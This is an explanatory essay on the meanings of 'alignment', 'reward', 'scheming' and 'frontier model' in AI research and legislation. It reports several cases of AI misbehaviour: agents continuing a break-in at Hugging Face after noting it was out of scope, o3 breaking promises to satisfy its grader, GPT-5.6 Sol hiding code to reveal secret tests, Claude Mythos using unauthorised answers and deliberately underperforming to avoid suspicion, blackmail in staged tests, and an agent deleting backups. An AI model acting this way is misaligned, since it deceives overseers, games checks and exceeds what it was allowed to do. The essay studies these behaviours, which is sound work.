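2. People who rely on the model pass on fewer falsehoods, so it also does better on social judiciousness.
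3. The change makes the model more competent. It may also come with a more accurate picture of the model's own situation, including whether someone is testing it.
4. If the model is working towards a harmful goal, this knowledge could help it evade oversight or deliberately underperform in a test.
5. Someone concerned with takeover may therefore oppose the change unless the developer adds specific safeguards.

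The fourth step applies only if the model has such a goal, and the third depends on the method. A developer could train a model to say "I don't know" more often, which would reduce false statements without obviously teaching it anything about its situation. Jha and colleagues have not measured the size of the trade-off, which they list as a question for future experiments. Their example shows that the ideals can conflict, but not that they often do.

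They also contrast positive alignment, which means having the properties people want, with negative alignment, which means lacking the properties they don't want. In logic the two can look identical. Let D(a) mean that the AI does action a, and W(a) that its developers want it to. For every action a, the paper writes positive alignment as

D(a) → W(a)

and negative alignment as

¬W(a) → ¬D(a).

The arrow means "if … then" and ¬ means "not". The two lines are equivalent, because "if the AI does it, the developers want it" rules out the same cases as "if the developers don't want it, the AI doesn't do it". Jha and colleagues say the difference lies in what people check. Testers can easily measure performance on a fixed set of mathematics problems, but they can't list everything a model should not do. After OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in 2025, its tests showed that they hallucinated at higher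 rates than the earlier GPT-4.5.

The formula for positive alignment is an odd choice because an AI that refuses every request satisfies it. "The AI does what we want" is more naturally written as W(a) → D(a), which is not equivalent to either line. A model that refuses everything fails this condition completely, even though it does nothing unwanted. Using this formula would strengthen the paper's case by making the conflict between being useful and avoiding harm explicit in the logic.

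### Objections to the analysis

Jha and colleagues reply to three objections, one of which is that people who argue about alignment either disagree only about values or share one broad concept that includes all three ideals. They answer that no single ideal can unite aims when progress on one undermines another. Such aims are incompatible, like being red all over and green all over, and not merely different, like being red and square. They also deny that the dispute is only about values. Almost nobody wants AI to take over, they argue, so researchers who give that danger low priority must think it unlikely, which is a disagreement about facts.

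Their point about facts is convincing, but the argument from conflict does not show that "alignment" has two meanings. A drug can lower a patient's blood pressure and damage the kidneys, and doctors do not conclude that "health" has two meanings. Someone could likewise keep a single broad concept of alignment and accept trade-offs within it. An official still could not tell from that concept which part to test, or how much of one part to give up for another.

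A milder objection is that the ideals usually support each other, even if they sometimes conflict. Jha and colleagues agree in part. They say that removing dangerous material from training data can serve both social judiciousness and takeover avoidance, with little loss of useful abilities. Outside evaluations may also serve all three ideals, but only if the evaluators look for the right thing. Jha and colleagues say that anyone who claims the ideals are broadly compatible should argue for it. They haven't measured how common the conflicts are, so they could also be asked to argue for their own view.

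The remaining objection is that a claim about how researchers use a word needs surveys or citation counts. Jha and colleagues reply that someone has to separate the concepts before anyone can count them. They cite a 2025 study that found that researchers on "AI ethics" and "AI safety" mostly cite work from their own group. This suggests two separate communities, but it can't establish whether their aims conflict.

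### Doing as asked and having good goals

A related distinction is between intent alignment, where an AI does what a particular person or company intends, and value alignment, where it acts on good values. Some forum writers would drop the word "alignment" and call the two problems "aimability" and "goalcraft". Engineers could solve aimability and still make an AI that faithfully serves a dictator.

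Training a model to follow instructions does not by itself address which goals the model should serve. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) observes that the same training objective can teach a model to draft a useful tutorial or a phishing email (a message that tricks people into giving away passwords). If a fraudster asks for a phishing email and the model writes an effective one, it is aligned with its user's intentions but not with what its developer, the victim or the police would have wanted.

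Aligning AI with "values" raises problems too. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticizes researchers for often leaving the term undefined and rarely asking whose values they mean. People disagree about values, and their views change. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) points out that a chatbot talking to millions of people could change the views they later use to judge it.

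Großmann notes that "intent", though it sounds more precise, can refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome that the user would have endorsed. Suppose a manager tells an AI agent to cut the company's data storage bill, and it deletes ten years of backups. The agent has followed the instruction and achieved the goal of saving money. But the manager expected it to delete duplicate files, and will not endorse the result if the main copy fails next week.

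Großmann argues that if nobody specifies the intention beforehand, people can later call almost any bad result "unintended", and "misalignment" comes to mean failure in general. He draws a comparison with negligence law, which judges people by what they could have known when they acted. A fair test of alignment has to state the intention in advance, because an aligned system may still cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may happen to cause none.

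The July break-in at Hugging Face meets this standard better than most incidents. Großmann quotes the written reasoning of one OpenAI agent, which described the attack as "outside intended scope" and then concluded that the agents should continue. Because the agent recorded the conflict before it went on, investigators did not have to infer the intention from the damage.

### Whether the word makes AI sound safer

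*Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* calls "alignment" a dangerous word because the confusions around it all make AI seem safer than it is. When a company says its model is aligned, it may mean only that the model usually follows instructions. A listener may think the company has checked what the model would do with much more power and has found good evidence that people could trust it. The essay calls finding such evidence "the assurance problem" and considers it unsolved. It also objects to treating alignment as something a model either has or lacks, because every existing model sometimes misbehaves.

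The essay also warns that methods that work on today's models might fail on much more capable ones, and that solving the technical problem would not settle whose intentions the AI serves. An AI perfectly aligned with a company could pursue profit in ways that harm everyone else.

Commercial incentives can also change what "alignment" means. A chatbot that follows instructions better is easier to sell, so a company can describe spending on its product as alignment research. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* quotes a critic, Dai, who says such work often becomes "product development in disguise". The same work can still make a model less harmful, for instance by teaching it to respect limits its user sets.

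The essay does not test how audiences understand "aligned", which can reassure people too much. "Misalignment" can instead cause too much alarm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer for policymakers from the Washington research institute CSIS, says that people use the term for behaviour of very different seriousness. Its mildest example is a model that advises someone to walk to a car wash to avoid traffic. More serious are models that blackmailed a fictional executive or hid their abilities in staged experiments. The most serious would be a model with a lasting goal that conflicts with human control, which no study had demonstrated in a released model. An official who reads that a model "showed misalignment" could imagine this last case when the developer had found something like the car wash advice.

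### Two meanings in the EU AI Act

Recital 110 of the EU AI Act lists dangers from general-purpose models that international discussions have identified, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" (European Commission, *Recital 110*). Bias, discrimination and disinformation appear later in the list as separate dangers. Alignment in this recital therefore concerns control, which is closest to takeover avoidance, and does not include social judiciousness.

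The word has a different meaning in Annex XI of the Act, which sets out the technical documentation that providers must keep. The annex, as reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, requires a description, where applicable, of "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning". Here alignment is something developers do to a model, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT, rather than a property of the finished model. A provider could describe this training in full without addressing whether people could control the result.

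Jha and colleagues criticise the Act for not separating their three ideals in its discussion of auditing. This is a little harsh, because the recital names human intent as the target and lists bias elsewhere, and the Act doesn't require anything called an "alignment audit". But the Act doesn't specify which human's intent counts. When a hospital uses a model, the developer, the hospital's managers, the doctor and the patient may all want different things from it.

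The safety chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is more precise, though the European Commission says it is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. The chapter lists misalignment with human intent and misalignment with human values as separate tendencies that providers should consider, and gives disregard for fundamental rights as an example of the latter. It also lists discriminatory bias and unreliable performance separately. A provider that follows the list has to consider something close to each of the three ideals, whichever it calls alignment.

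### One model and three alignment audits

Some American proposals for AI audits in 2026 did not state what property the audits should measure. In July, members of both parties introduced a House bill that would bring in audits and transparency reports for frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). In September, a group of organisations wrote to Senate leaders to demand mandatory, independent audits of AI models, in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The letter does not mention alignment or specify what auditors should measure. Its references to models escaping human oversight suggest a concern with control, but the signatories include Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media as well as the Future of Life Institute, and they might not all want auditors to test for the same property.

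Suppose a law did require an independent "alignment audit" of any AI model that a public body uses. A city's benefits office has a model that selects claims for fraud investigation. The office has told it to flag claims that resemble those its investigators pursued in the past. Those investigators had been quicker to suspect people who wrote poor English. Three auditors examine the model, each with a different ideal in mind:

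| Ideal | What the auditor does | What the auditor finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Gives the model 1,000 sample claims and compares its choices with the office's instructions | It follows the instructions in 990 cases | Pass |
| Social judiciousness | Compares how often the model flags honest claimants from different groups | It flags 200 of 10,000 who write fluent English and 600 of 10,000 who don't | Fail |
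| Takeover avoidance | Gives the model tools in a simulated office, announces that it will be replaced, and watches for attempts to copy itself or switch off the logs | No such attempts | No sign of danger, which is weaker than a pass |

Because the model follows its instructions, it flags honest people with poor English three times as often as other honest people. If the city hires only the first auditor, it can truthfully announce that the model has passed its alignment audit, though a claimant who has waited two months for rent money would find this hard to believe.

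The three audits also require different kinds of access. The first auditor can work with the model's answers alone. The second needs the office's records and has to see what staff do with the flags. The third needs a realistic simulation and preferably the model's written reasoning. Legislators can't specify what the company or the city must hand over unless they specify which audit the law requires.

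The CSIS explainer recommends that CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, work with others on common templates for classifying and reporting misaligned behaviour, which would help to distinguish careless errors from attempts to evade oversight. But CSIS defines misalignment as a departure from what developers or users intended, and the model did exactly what the benefits office asked. Under a template built on that definition, nobody would have to report the model's treatment of claimants with poor English.

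## Reward, objectives and goals

People who ask whether an AI is aligned usually assume that it has goals, and the vocabulary of reinforcement learning encourages the idea that its goal is to get reward. In reinforcement learning, developers train a model by trial and error, and the training program adjusts the model using a score called the "reward". In ordinary English, a reward is something people want and may work to get, but the program can use this score even if nothing in the model indicates that the score exists.

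### How reinforcement learning works

Researchers use "agent" for the learner and "environment" for everything it acts on. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) describes a cycle in which the agent acts and the environment changes, repeating until the task ends. The agent's policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability. In a chatbot, the policy is the trained network and an action is a piece of text. Developers decide what earns reward, often by writing a program called a grader that checks, for example, whether the agent's code passes a set of tests.

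A good move in backgammon may pay off only at the end of the game. Training therefore aims at the return, which adds later rewards to the present one:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Each r is the reward at one step. The discount factor γ is at most 1 and usually makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9 and an agent gets no reward for its first two moves and a reward of 1 for its third, the return is 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81. *Computations of the slice genus and the unknotting number of links* (2026), which applies the method to knots, sets γ to 1 so that a better answer always gets a higher return, however late the agent finds it.

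The training program then has to turn the return into a change in the policy. The basic policy-gradient update does this for each adjustable number θ in the policy:

new θ = old θ + α × G × (d/dθ) log p(a)

Here α is the step size, G is the return that followed action a, and p(a) is the probability the policy gave that action. The last factor shows which way to move θ to make the action more likely. Take a policy with only two actions, A and B, and one adjustable number:

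1. The probability of A is p = 1 / (1 + e^−θ). At the start θ is 0, so A and B each have a probability of 0.5.
2. The policy happens to pick A, and the grader returns a reward of 1.
3. For this policy the last factor equals 1 − p, which is 0.5. With a step size of 1, θ rises from 0 to 0.5.
4. The probability of A is now 1 / (1 + e^−0.5), or about 0.62.

The reward changed the policy, but the policy never received it as an input. Nothing in the calculation represents anticipating or enjoying the reward of 1. The update would have been the same even if action B would have earned 10, because training can respond only to actions the policy tries.

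*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) shows this limit in models that had to open chests, usually with a key but sometimes with a hammer. When their initial training text contained very few switches to the hammer, reinforcement learning reduced the already small probability of switching by between a quarter and a half, because it kept reinforcing the key, which usually worked. When 1 in 23 decisions in the text was a switch, the models learned to switch in 9 out of 10 training runs.

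In economics, a reward affects behaviour in advance, through what people expect. An employer offers a bonus for punctuality in the hope that workers will want the money and arrive on time. A training reward has its effect after the agent has acted, and the agent doesn't have to expect anything. An official who reads that a company "rewards its model for honesty" might therefore imagine an employee who stays honest for as long as the bonus lasts. Technically, the phrase means only that training made answers the grader scored as honest more frequent. If the grader mistook confident answers for honest ones, training made the model more confident.

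### Turner's objection to the word

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) says that the everyday meaning of "reward" can mislead specialists too. He wrote his doctoral thesis on the theory of reinforcement learning, and says he still believed that trained agents try to maximise reward. He proposes replacing "reward" with "cognition-updater" to see which arguments still hold.

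Suppose a person presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led the robot to the bin, such as those for recognising rubbish and picking it up. Turner questions whether the robot, on learning what the button does, would want to seize it and press it forever, as many people expect, because its training has strengthened computations about rubbish. Pressing the button would train it to care about buttons instead, and less rubbish would then reach the bin.

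One objection is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward, so it should favor agents that seek reward. Turner replies that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet few people make that their main aim. Training also selects for anything that reliably accompanies reward. If the goal in a maze is always the only red object, selecting for reward equally selects for reaching red things. He also rejects appeals to theorems about optimal policies, because they assume that the agent explores far more than any real agent does. By the same reasoning, everyone would end up addicted to cocaine.

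Some researchers who replied to Turner accepted his mechanism but not his forecast. Paul Christiano argued that once a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to lead to reward will tend to outperform simply trying to complete the task, and that training will favour whatever performs better. Lukas Finnveden gave the example of a model trained on human ratings, which can almost always do slightly better by working out which answer the rater will like most. Steve Byrnes would have softened "won't try to maximise reward" to "won't necessarily". Richard Ngo thought Turner had stated the point far too strongly and had overestimated how many people made the mistake.

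Turner later extended his complaint to other suggestive words, including "optimal" and "agent", and said that much of the case for accident risk from AI rests on word games. In the forum debate that followed, several people agreed that the words were suggestive but denied that the case depended on them. One replaced "reward" with "whatever led to reinforcement" in a well-known argument that an AI might seize power, and thought the argument was just as strong. Another preferred to challenge faulty reasoning when it occurred, because a researcher can say that reinforcement learning maximises reward without misunderstanding how. A practical objection was that keeping long replacement phrases in mind leaves people less attention for the argument. Asking for a concrete example might work better.

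Substitution is a useful test because it can be applied to each argument separately. "The AI will seize its reward button, because reward is what it wants" sounds much weaker when "reward" is replaced with "a number used in an update", but "If the grader has a flaw, training may teach the model to exploit it" remains just as strong.

The word "goal" is similarly ambiguous. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes target states, which an agent acts to bring about, from success metrics, which are used in training to score the results. A delivery robot might act to get a parcel to the right door, while its developers train it on customers' ratings. Once training stops, the ratings no longer change the robot's behavior, but it still acts to get parcels to the right door.

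### Models that follow their grader

Whether a trained model pursues its grader's approval is a question for experiments. It is a hard one, because a model that wants approval and a model that does as its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader approves of what the developers intend. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, defined reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. It then proceeded as follows:

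1. It took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that had included no safety training.
2. It fine-tuned two copies of each version on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. In one copy's documents the grader preferred one thing and another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. In the other copy's documents the preferences were the other way round.
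3. It gave both copies the same tasks and compared what they did.

The measure is the difference between the copies:

grader gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of f when the grader prefers the opposite)

where f is some feature of the model's work, such as using double quotation marks in code. The opposing party is essential. If the documents had mentioned only the grader's taste for double quotation marks, the model might have inferred that users liked them too and used them to please the users.

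Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions of o3 sided more with the grader on harmless matters of style. When two other parties disagreed, the gap between them changed comparatively little. The researchers then tested honesty by requiring the model to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish the task.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise after learning that the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise after learning that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
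|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

As the 9% shows, the late version mostly kept its word when it believed that the grader valued honesty. Højmark and colleagues caution that such a model may be honest only while it thinks someone is grading honesty.

The researchers also checked the measure on models whose inclinations they knew. They trained three copies of an open model, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure correctly identified which party each copy was trained to please. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, adds two models that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in tests. The gap rose from 33 to 86 points in one but moved far less in the other, which had a weaker habit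 of exploiting tests.

The results apply to a narrow set of coding tasks and to unreleased versions of one model. The invented documents may also have had side effects, since both sets made the early version break fewer promises, perhaps by making it more attentive to honesty in general. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, independently looked for the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. This was a project on a training course, and Olmo's training differs from o3's, so the original finding may well be right about o3. But Meinke (2026), a co-author of the o3 study, claims in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking, which looks too broad given the Olmo result.

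### Why a trait can spread without anyone rewarding it

A model may start to reason about its grader even if nobody sets out to teach it to. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains such changes with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how traits spread through a population. If training multiplied each kind of attempt in proportion to its reward, and nothing else changed, the equation would reduce to

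change in the share with the trait = Cov(reward, trait) / average reward

where Cov, the covariance, measures how far two things rise and fall together. Suppose half of a model's attempts at some problems include reasoning about the grader. These earn 0.8 on average and the rest earn 0.6. The covariance is then 0.05 and the average reward 0.7, so the share of attempts with such reasoning would rise from 50% to about 57% in one round. The grader never looked for the trait, which spread because it accompanied success.

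In one study, researchers tracked internal features of a model while it trained on school mathematics problems. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction of its later change, though the size of the change varied.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) presents a broader framework called trait selection decomposition. It measures the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, so that researchers can test arguments that until now have mostly been verbal. One prediction is that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. For example, a model can't use its skill at picking up rubbish to write sonnets, but asking what the grader wants may help with both tasks. *Physics of RL*, an earlier mathematical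 toy model, led to the same hypothesis, and Turner had raised the possibility himself in 2022.

Turner has since revised part of his view. He originally argued that an agent early in training has no concept of reward, so training has no thoughts about reward to strengthen. Language models, however, are trained on a great deal of text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. He still predicts that ordinary training won't on its own produce a model that tries to control the reward signal. In one Anthropic experiment that gradually nudged a model towards doing this, the model altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

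The everyday reading of "reward" therefore misdescribes the method. The update in the worked example would be the same whether or not the policy contained any information about a grader. But the everyday reading can roughly describe a particular trained model, and it seems to describe late versions of o3. They come close even to Turner's strict definition of a "reward optimizer", a model that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. In one published transcript, a user asked for a random odd number, but stray text suggested that the grader would reward even ones. The model answered 4. The researchers picked that transcript by hand, so it doesn't show that the model does this reliably.

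### Reward hacking, cheating and scheming in reports of risk

Reports about dangerous behaviour often use words that imply a state of mind, and "reward hacking" is the most technical of them. *Against Proxy* groups it with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Security engineers use "hacking" to mean a break-in, but reward hacking need not involve one. A model that writes the expected answers into its program instead of solving the problem is reward hacking.

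The best-known example is a boat in a racing game, which went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, from 2016, introduced it as a case in which a badly specified reward encourages an agent to "subvert its environment". "Subvert" suggests a plot, but the program had no idea what a race was. Ten years later Meinke used the same boat to correct people who confuse reward hacking with reward-seeking. His examples cover all four combinations:

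| What happens | Reward hacking | Reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| The boat goes round in circles | Yes | No |
| A model considers faking its test results, decides that a grader would notice, and does the work properly | No | Yes |
| A model fakes its test results because it expects a higher score | Yes | Yes |
| A model does the work without considering the score | No | No |

A regulator who asked companies only about reward hacking would not learn about models that behave well because they expect a grader to notice. Meinke considers such models dangerous because they may behave badly once they predict that nobody is checking, and he attributes the July break-in at Hugging Face to this kind of model. He argues that training had surely never rewarded an attack on that company, so the agents must have worked out that it might raise their scores.

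"Cheating" and "motive" are everyday words used for similar behaviour. Højmark and colleagues report that METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with that software. The model had hidden code in its interim submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. A teacher who accuses a pupil of cheating implies that the pupil knew the rule and broke it on purpose. METR's rate measures only what a model did, so showing that the model knew better requires separate evidence. The motives that investigators found in the agents' written reasoning after the July break-in also need separate evidence because, as Højmark and colleagues point out, what a model writes about its reasons often does not match its final action neatly.

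"Scheming" has spread furthest from research into policy. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defined it as "pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing some other agenda", but reported only behaviours "consistent with scheming" in controlled tests, which is a weaker claim. Apollo Research, OpenAI's partner in that work, said in *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) that it wanted to understand whether and how scheming would arise in future systems, which treats it as an open question. In September 2026 Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, testified to the US Senate. According to the summary on Apollo's website, he spoke about "AI scheming" and proposed steps to take "before models learn to hide deception".

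The one-sentence summary omits the words "consistent with" and "controlled tests", and its last phrase seems to presuppose that models already deceive. A single sentence has little room for qualifications, and the evidence had grown in the meantime. But a Senate aide who read only the summary would not learn that the 2025 findings came from staged situations.

Some researchers think the problem starts in the research papers. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language. The ape researchers credited animals with human traits too readily, relied on striking anecdotes and lacked a strong theory to test. When the chimpanzee Washoe signed "water" and then "bird" near a swan, admirers thought she had invented a name for it, but she may have been naming two things she could see. The paper argues that studies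 of scheming have the same weaknesses, and warns against describing a model's output in terms of beliefs and desires without evidence that rules out simpler explanations.

One reply is that researchers can use such words without implying anything about feelings. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* says that its "motivations" are mostly features inside the network that mediate behaviour, not felt desires. Words that imply purpose can also be the shortest accurate description. Anthropic has reported that its Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers to a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This is hard to describe without saying that the model was hiding something.

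The reply works better for some studies than for others. The o3 experiment meets much of the demand for rigour because it compares copies that differ only in the documents they learned from, and defines reward-seeking by a measurable difference. A single alarming transcript has no such comparison. In either case, a disclaimer about feelings helps only people who read it, and press reports and summaries for legislators usually leave it out.

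### Objectives and intended purpose in the law

Legal definitions of AI also refer to goals. Under the EU AI Act, as reproduced in *Article 3 Definitions* (2024), an AI system works out how to generate its outputs "for explicit or implicit objectives". The phrase comes from the OECD's definition, and California's SB 53 uses it too. The EU Act does not define "objective", but it defines "intended purpose" as the use for which the provider intends the system, according to its instructions, advertising and technical documentation.

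The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the definition of an AI system distinguish between explicit and implicit objectives. Explicit objectives are goals that the developer encodes directly. One of the Commission's examples is the optimisation of a cumulative reward, which reinforcement learning researchers call the return. Implicit objectives are goals that nobody stated but that people can deduce from the system's behaviour or underlying assumptions. They may arise from the training data or from the system's interaction with its environment. The Commission calls objectives "internal" to the system, meaning the goals of its tasks, not desires. The system's intended purpose is external and includes the setting in which people will use it.

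Suppose a firm sells an automated telephone assistant whose intended purpose is to help customers sort out their bills. The developer trained it on an explicit objective, a reward for every call that ends without a transfer to a human. In practice it wears callers down until they hang up, so an observer could deduce an implicit objective of ending calls. The Act defines a system's "performance" as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, so this assistant could earn a nearly perfect reward and still perform badly in the legal sense. An engineer who reported the reward to a regulator as "performance" would be using the wrong measure.

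Because objectives may be implicit, a company can't easily escape the definition by arguing that its software has no goals. But many of the Act's consequences depend on the system's intended purpose, including whether most systems count as high-risk. A provider can describe that purpose accurately in its documents without knowing that the model has learned to pursue graders' approval. That objective would be implicit in the Commission's sense, and the provider would have to look for it in the model's behaviour, because it wouldn't appear in the reward function or the sales material.

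## Frontier model and superintelligence: terms that decide which systems a law covers

A system's intended purpose is a poor guide to how capable its underlying model is, so legislators who want extra rules for the most capable models need another test. The usual term for those models, "frontier model", does not work as a test because it refers to whichever models are currently the most advanced, and that changes each time a company releases a better one.

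*Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) collects the main definitions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI companies founded in 2023, counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. The Seoul commitments cover models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Both definitions compare a model with its rivals, so a model can stop counting as frontier without changing. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and co-authors, instead used the term for highly capable models that could be dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Such a model remains frontier under this definition even after its rivals overtake it.

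A performance ranking makes an awkward legal test because a company would have to know how well its rivals' models perform, and someone would have to choose the benchmarks. The ranking also leaves room for judgement, as when OpenAI said in 2025 that its new GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Legislators have mostly turned instead to training compute, the total amount of arithmetic done to train a model.

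### How to estimate training compute

The unit is the floating-point operation, one addition or multiplication of the kind of number that computers use for decimals. The threshold is 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) in the EU AI Act and 10^26, ten times as many, in California's SB 53.

Engineers use a simple rule to estimate the total for a language model:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. For each token, the network uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations.

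Take an invented model called Heron, with 500 billion parameters, which its developer trains on 12 trillion tokens:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (1.2 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

Heron's estimated total is well over the EU's threshold and about a third of California's. The estimate assumes that the model uses every parameter for every token, but many recent models use only a fraction of them. If Heron used 50 billion of its 500 billion parameters for each token, the total would be 3.6 × 10^24, below both thresholds, though its developer could still advertise it as a 500-billion-parameter model.

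The abbreviations are also easy to confuse. FLOP, with the plural FLOPs, usually means a number of operations, while FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means floating-point operations *per second*, which is a speed. If Heron's developer has 10,000 chips that each do 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, together they do 4 × 10^18 a second and need 9 million seconds, or about 104 days, to train Heron. A computer that ran at 10^25 operations a second would need less than four seconds. An official who mistook the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations for a speed would conclude that it applied to no existing machine.

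Some rules use both total operations and operations per second. President Biden's 2023 executive order set reporting thresholds of 10^26 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations per second for a computing cluster.

### What California and the EU do with the number

In California, a model with a broad training data set and general uses is a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations. According to the text from Counsel Stack, that total includes the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". If Heron's developer used another 7 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, the total would rise to 1.06 × 10^26 and Heron would become a frontier model, which it would not be under a rule that counted only pre-training.

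A start-up that downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it for a few days most likely falls outside the law, even though the counting rule might seem to cover it. A "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold.

The EU AI Act's category is the general-purpose model with systemic risk, and the Act never uses the word "frontier". The underlying test, in Article 3(64), is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to meet this test once its training exceeds 10^25 operations. As Rijo explains, the provider must then notify the European Commission within two weeks. The provider can also try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

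Heron's developer would therefore have to notify the Commission, but could argue that Heron was far less capable than its rivals. California's law would not cover Heron, however well it performs, because 3.6 × 10^25 is below the threshold. American laws are converging on this simpler approach. New York's RAISE Act originally required that a model's training compute cost at least $100 million, and it also covered models distilled from others. According to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's wording. An Illinois law and a draft federal bill use the same threshold.

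### The argument over compute thresholds

Rijo's short case for compute is that it is easy to count and hard to fake. Before training begins, a developer also knows roughly how much compute the training will use, but nobody can yet test the model's capabilities.

Michelle Lopes Maldonado argued in an August 2026 piece for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, that the thresholds lacked a strong technical basis and matched legislators' aims less and less. No model on the market had crossed the 10^26 threshold when Biden's order introduced it. Grok 3 became the first to do so in February 2025. Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

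Maldonado also argues that compute is becoming a worse guide to capability. Better training methods produce the same ability with fewer operations. Distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, can reproduce much of the larger model's behaviour with a fraction of the compute. And "reasoning" models do much of their computation when they answer a question, which a count of training operations doesn't include.

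The projection of 200 models is weaker evidence than it looks. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon in 2025 can still do so in 2030, when 199 others may also be able to. A legislature that cares about danger, as Anderljung and his co-authors did, should want to cover all of them. The growing number is a problem only for a legislature that wanted to regulate just the few leading models. Maldonado seems to want both a definition based on dangerous capabilities and a category that stays small, and these may not be compatible.

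The point about distillation is harder to answer because it holds whichever aim the legislature had. A company could distil Heron's successor into a model that took 10^24 operations to train and was nearly as good at finding flaws in software. California's definition would cover the original but not the distilled model.

Maldonado proposes that Congress direct CAISI to write a definition based on the capabilities the laws are meant to address, and to update it regularly in consultation with industry. Such a definition would fit the risks better. But companies would no longer know before training whether the law applied to them, and they would have some influence over the definition.

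The existing laws allow for some updating. The Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new law, to keep up with more efficient algorithms and hardware. An earlier version of California's SB 53 let the state's attorney general adjust which developers it covered, but the legislature removed this power, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Instead, the state's Department of Technology will recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and legislators will have to pass a new law to adopt them.

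### Superintelligence in research and politics

Compute thresholds give everyone a common number to debate, but "superintelligence" has no agreed measure. It is also one of many terms for advanced AI systems. LawAI's literature review *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* found 101 definitions of 69 such terms.

"Superintelligence" generally refers to a theoretical AI that would surpass even "artificial general intelligence", which would equal human reasoning, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Some writers use the best people in each profession as the standard. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, and his *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) describes AIs at least as good as the best human experts in every field.

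In September 2026 President Trump began using "superintelligence" for AI in general, including the chatbots people already use, because the word "artificial" makes AI "sound fake". He told the UN General Assembly that whoever wins superintelligence wins. The next day Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. They and Trump meant different things by the word, but anyone who heard both might have thought they disagreed about a single technology.

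Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a system is superintelligent if it exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

The sponsors had narrowed the first half since they announced the bill. Their 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* by Sanders and Casar, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Leading models arguably meet that standard already, since they write software, translate and answer legal questions about as well as many professionals. The change to "beats" and "most" raises the threshold considerably.

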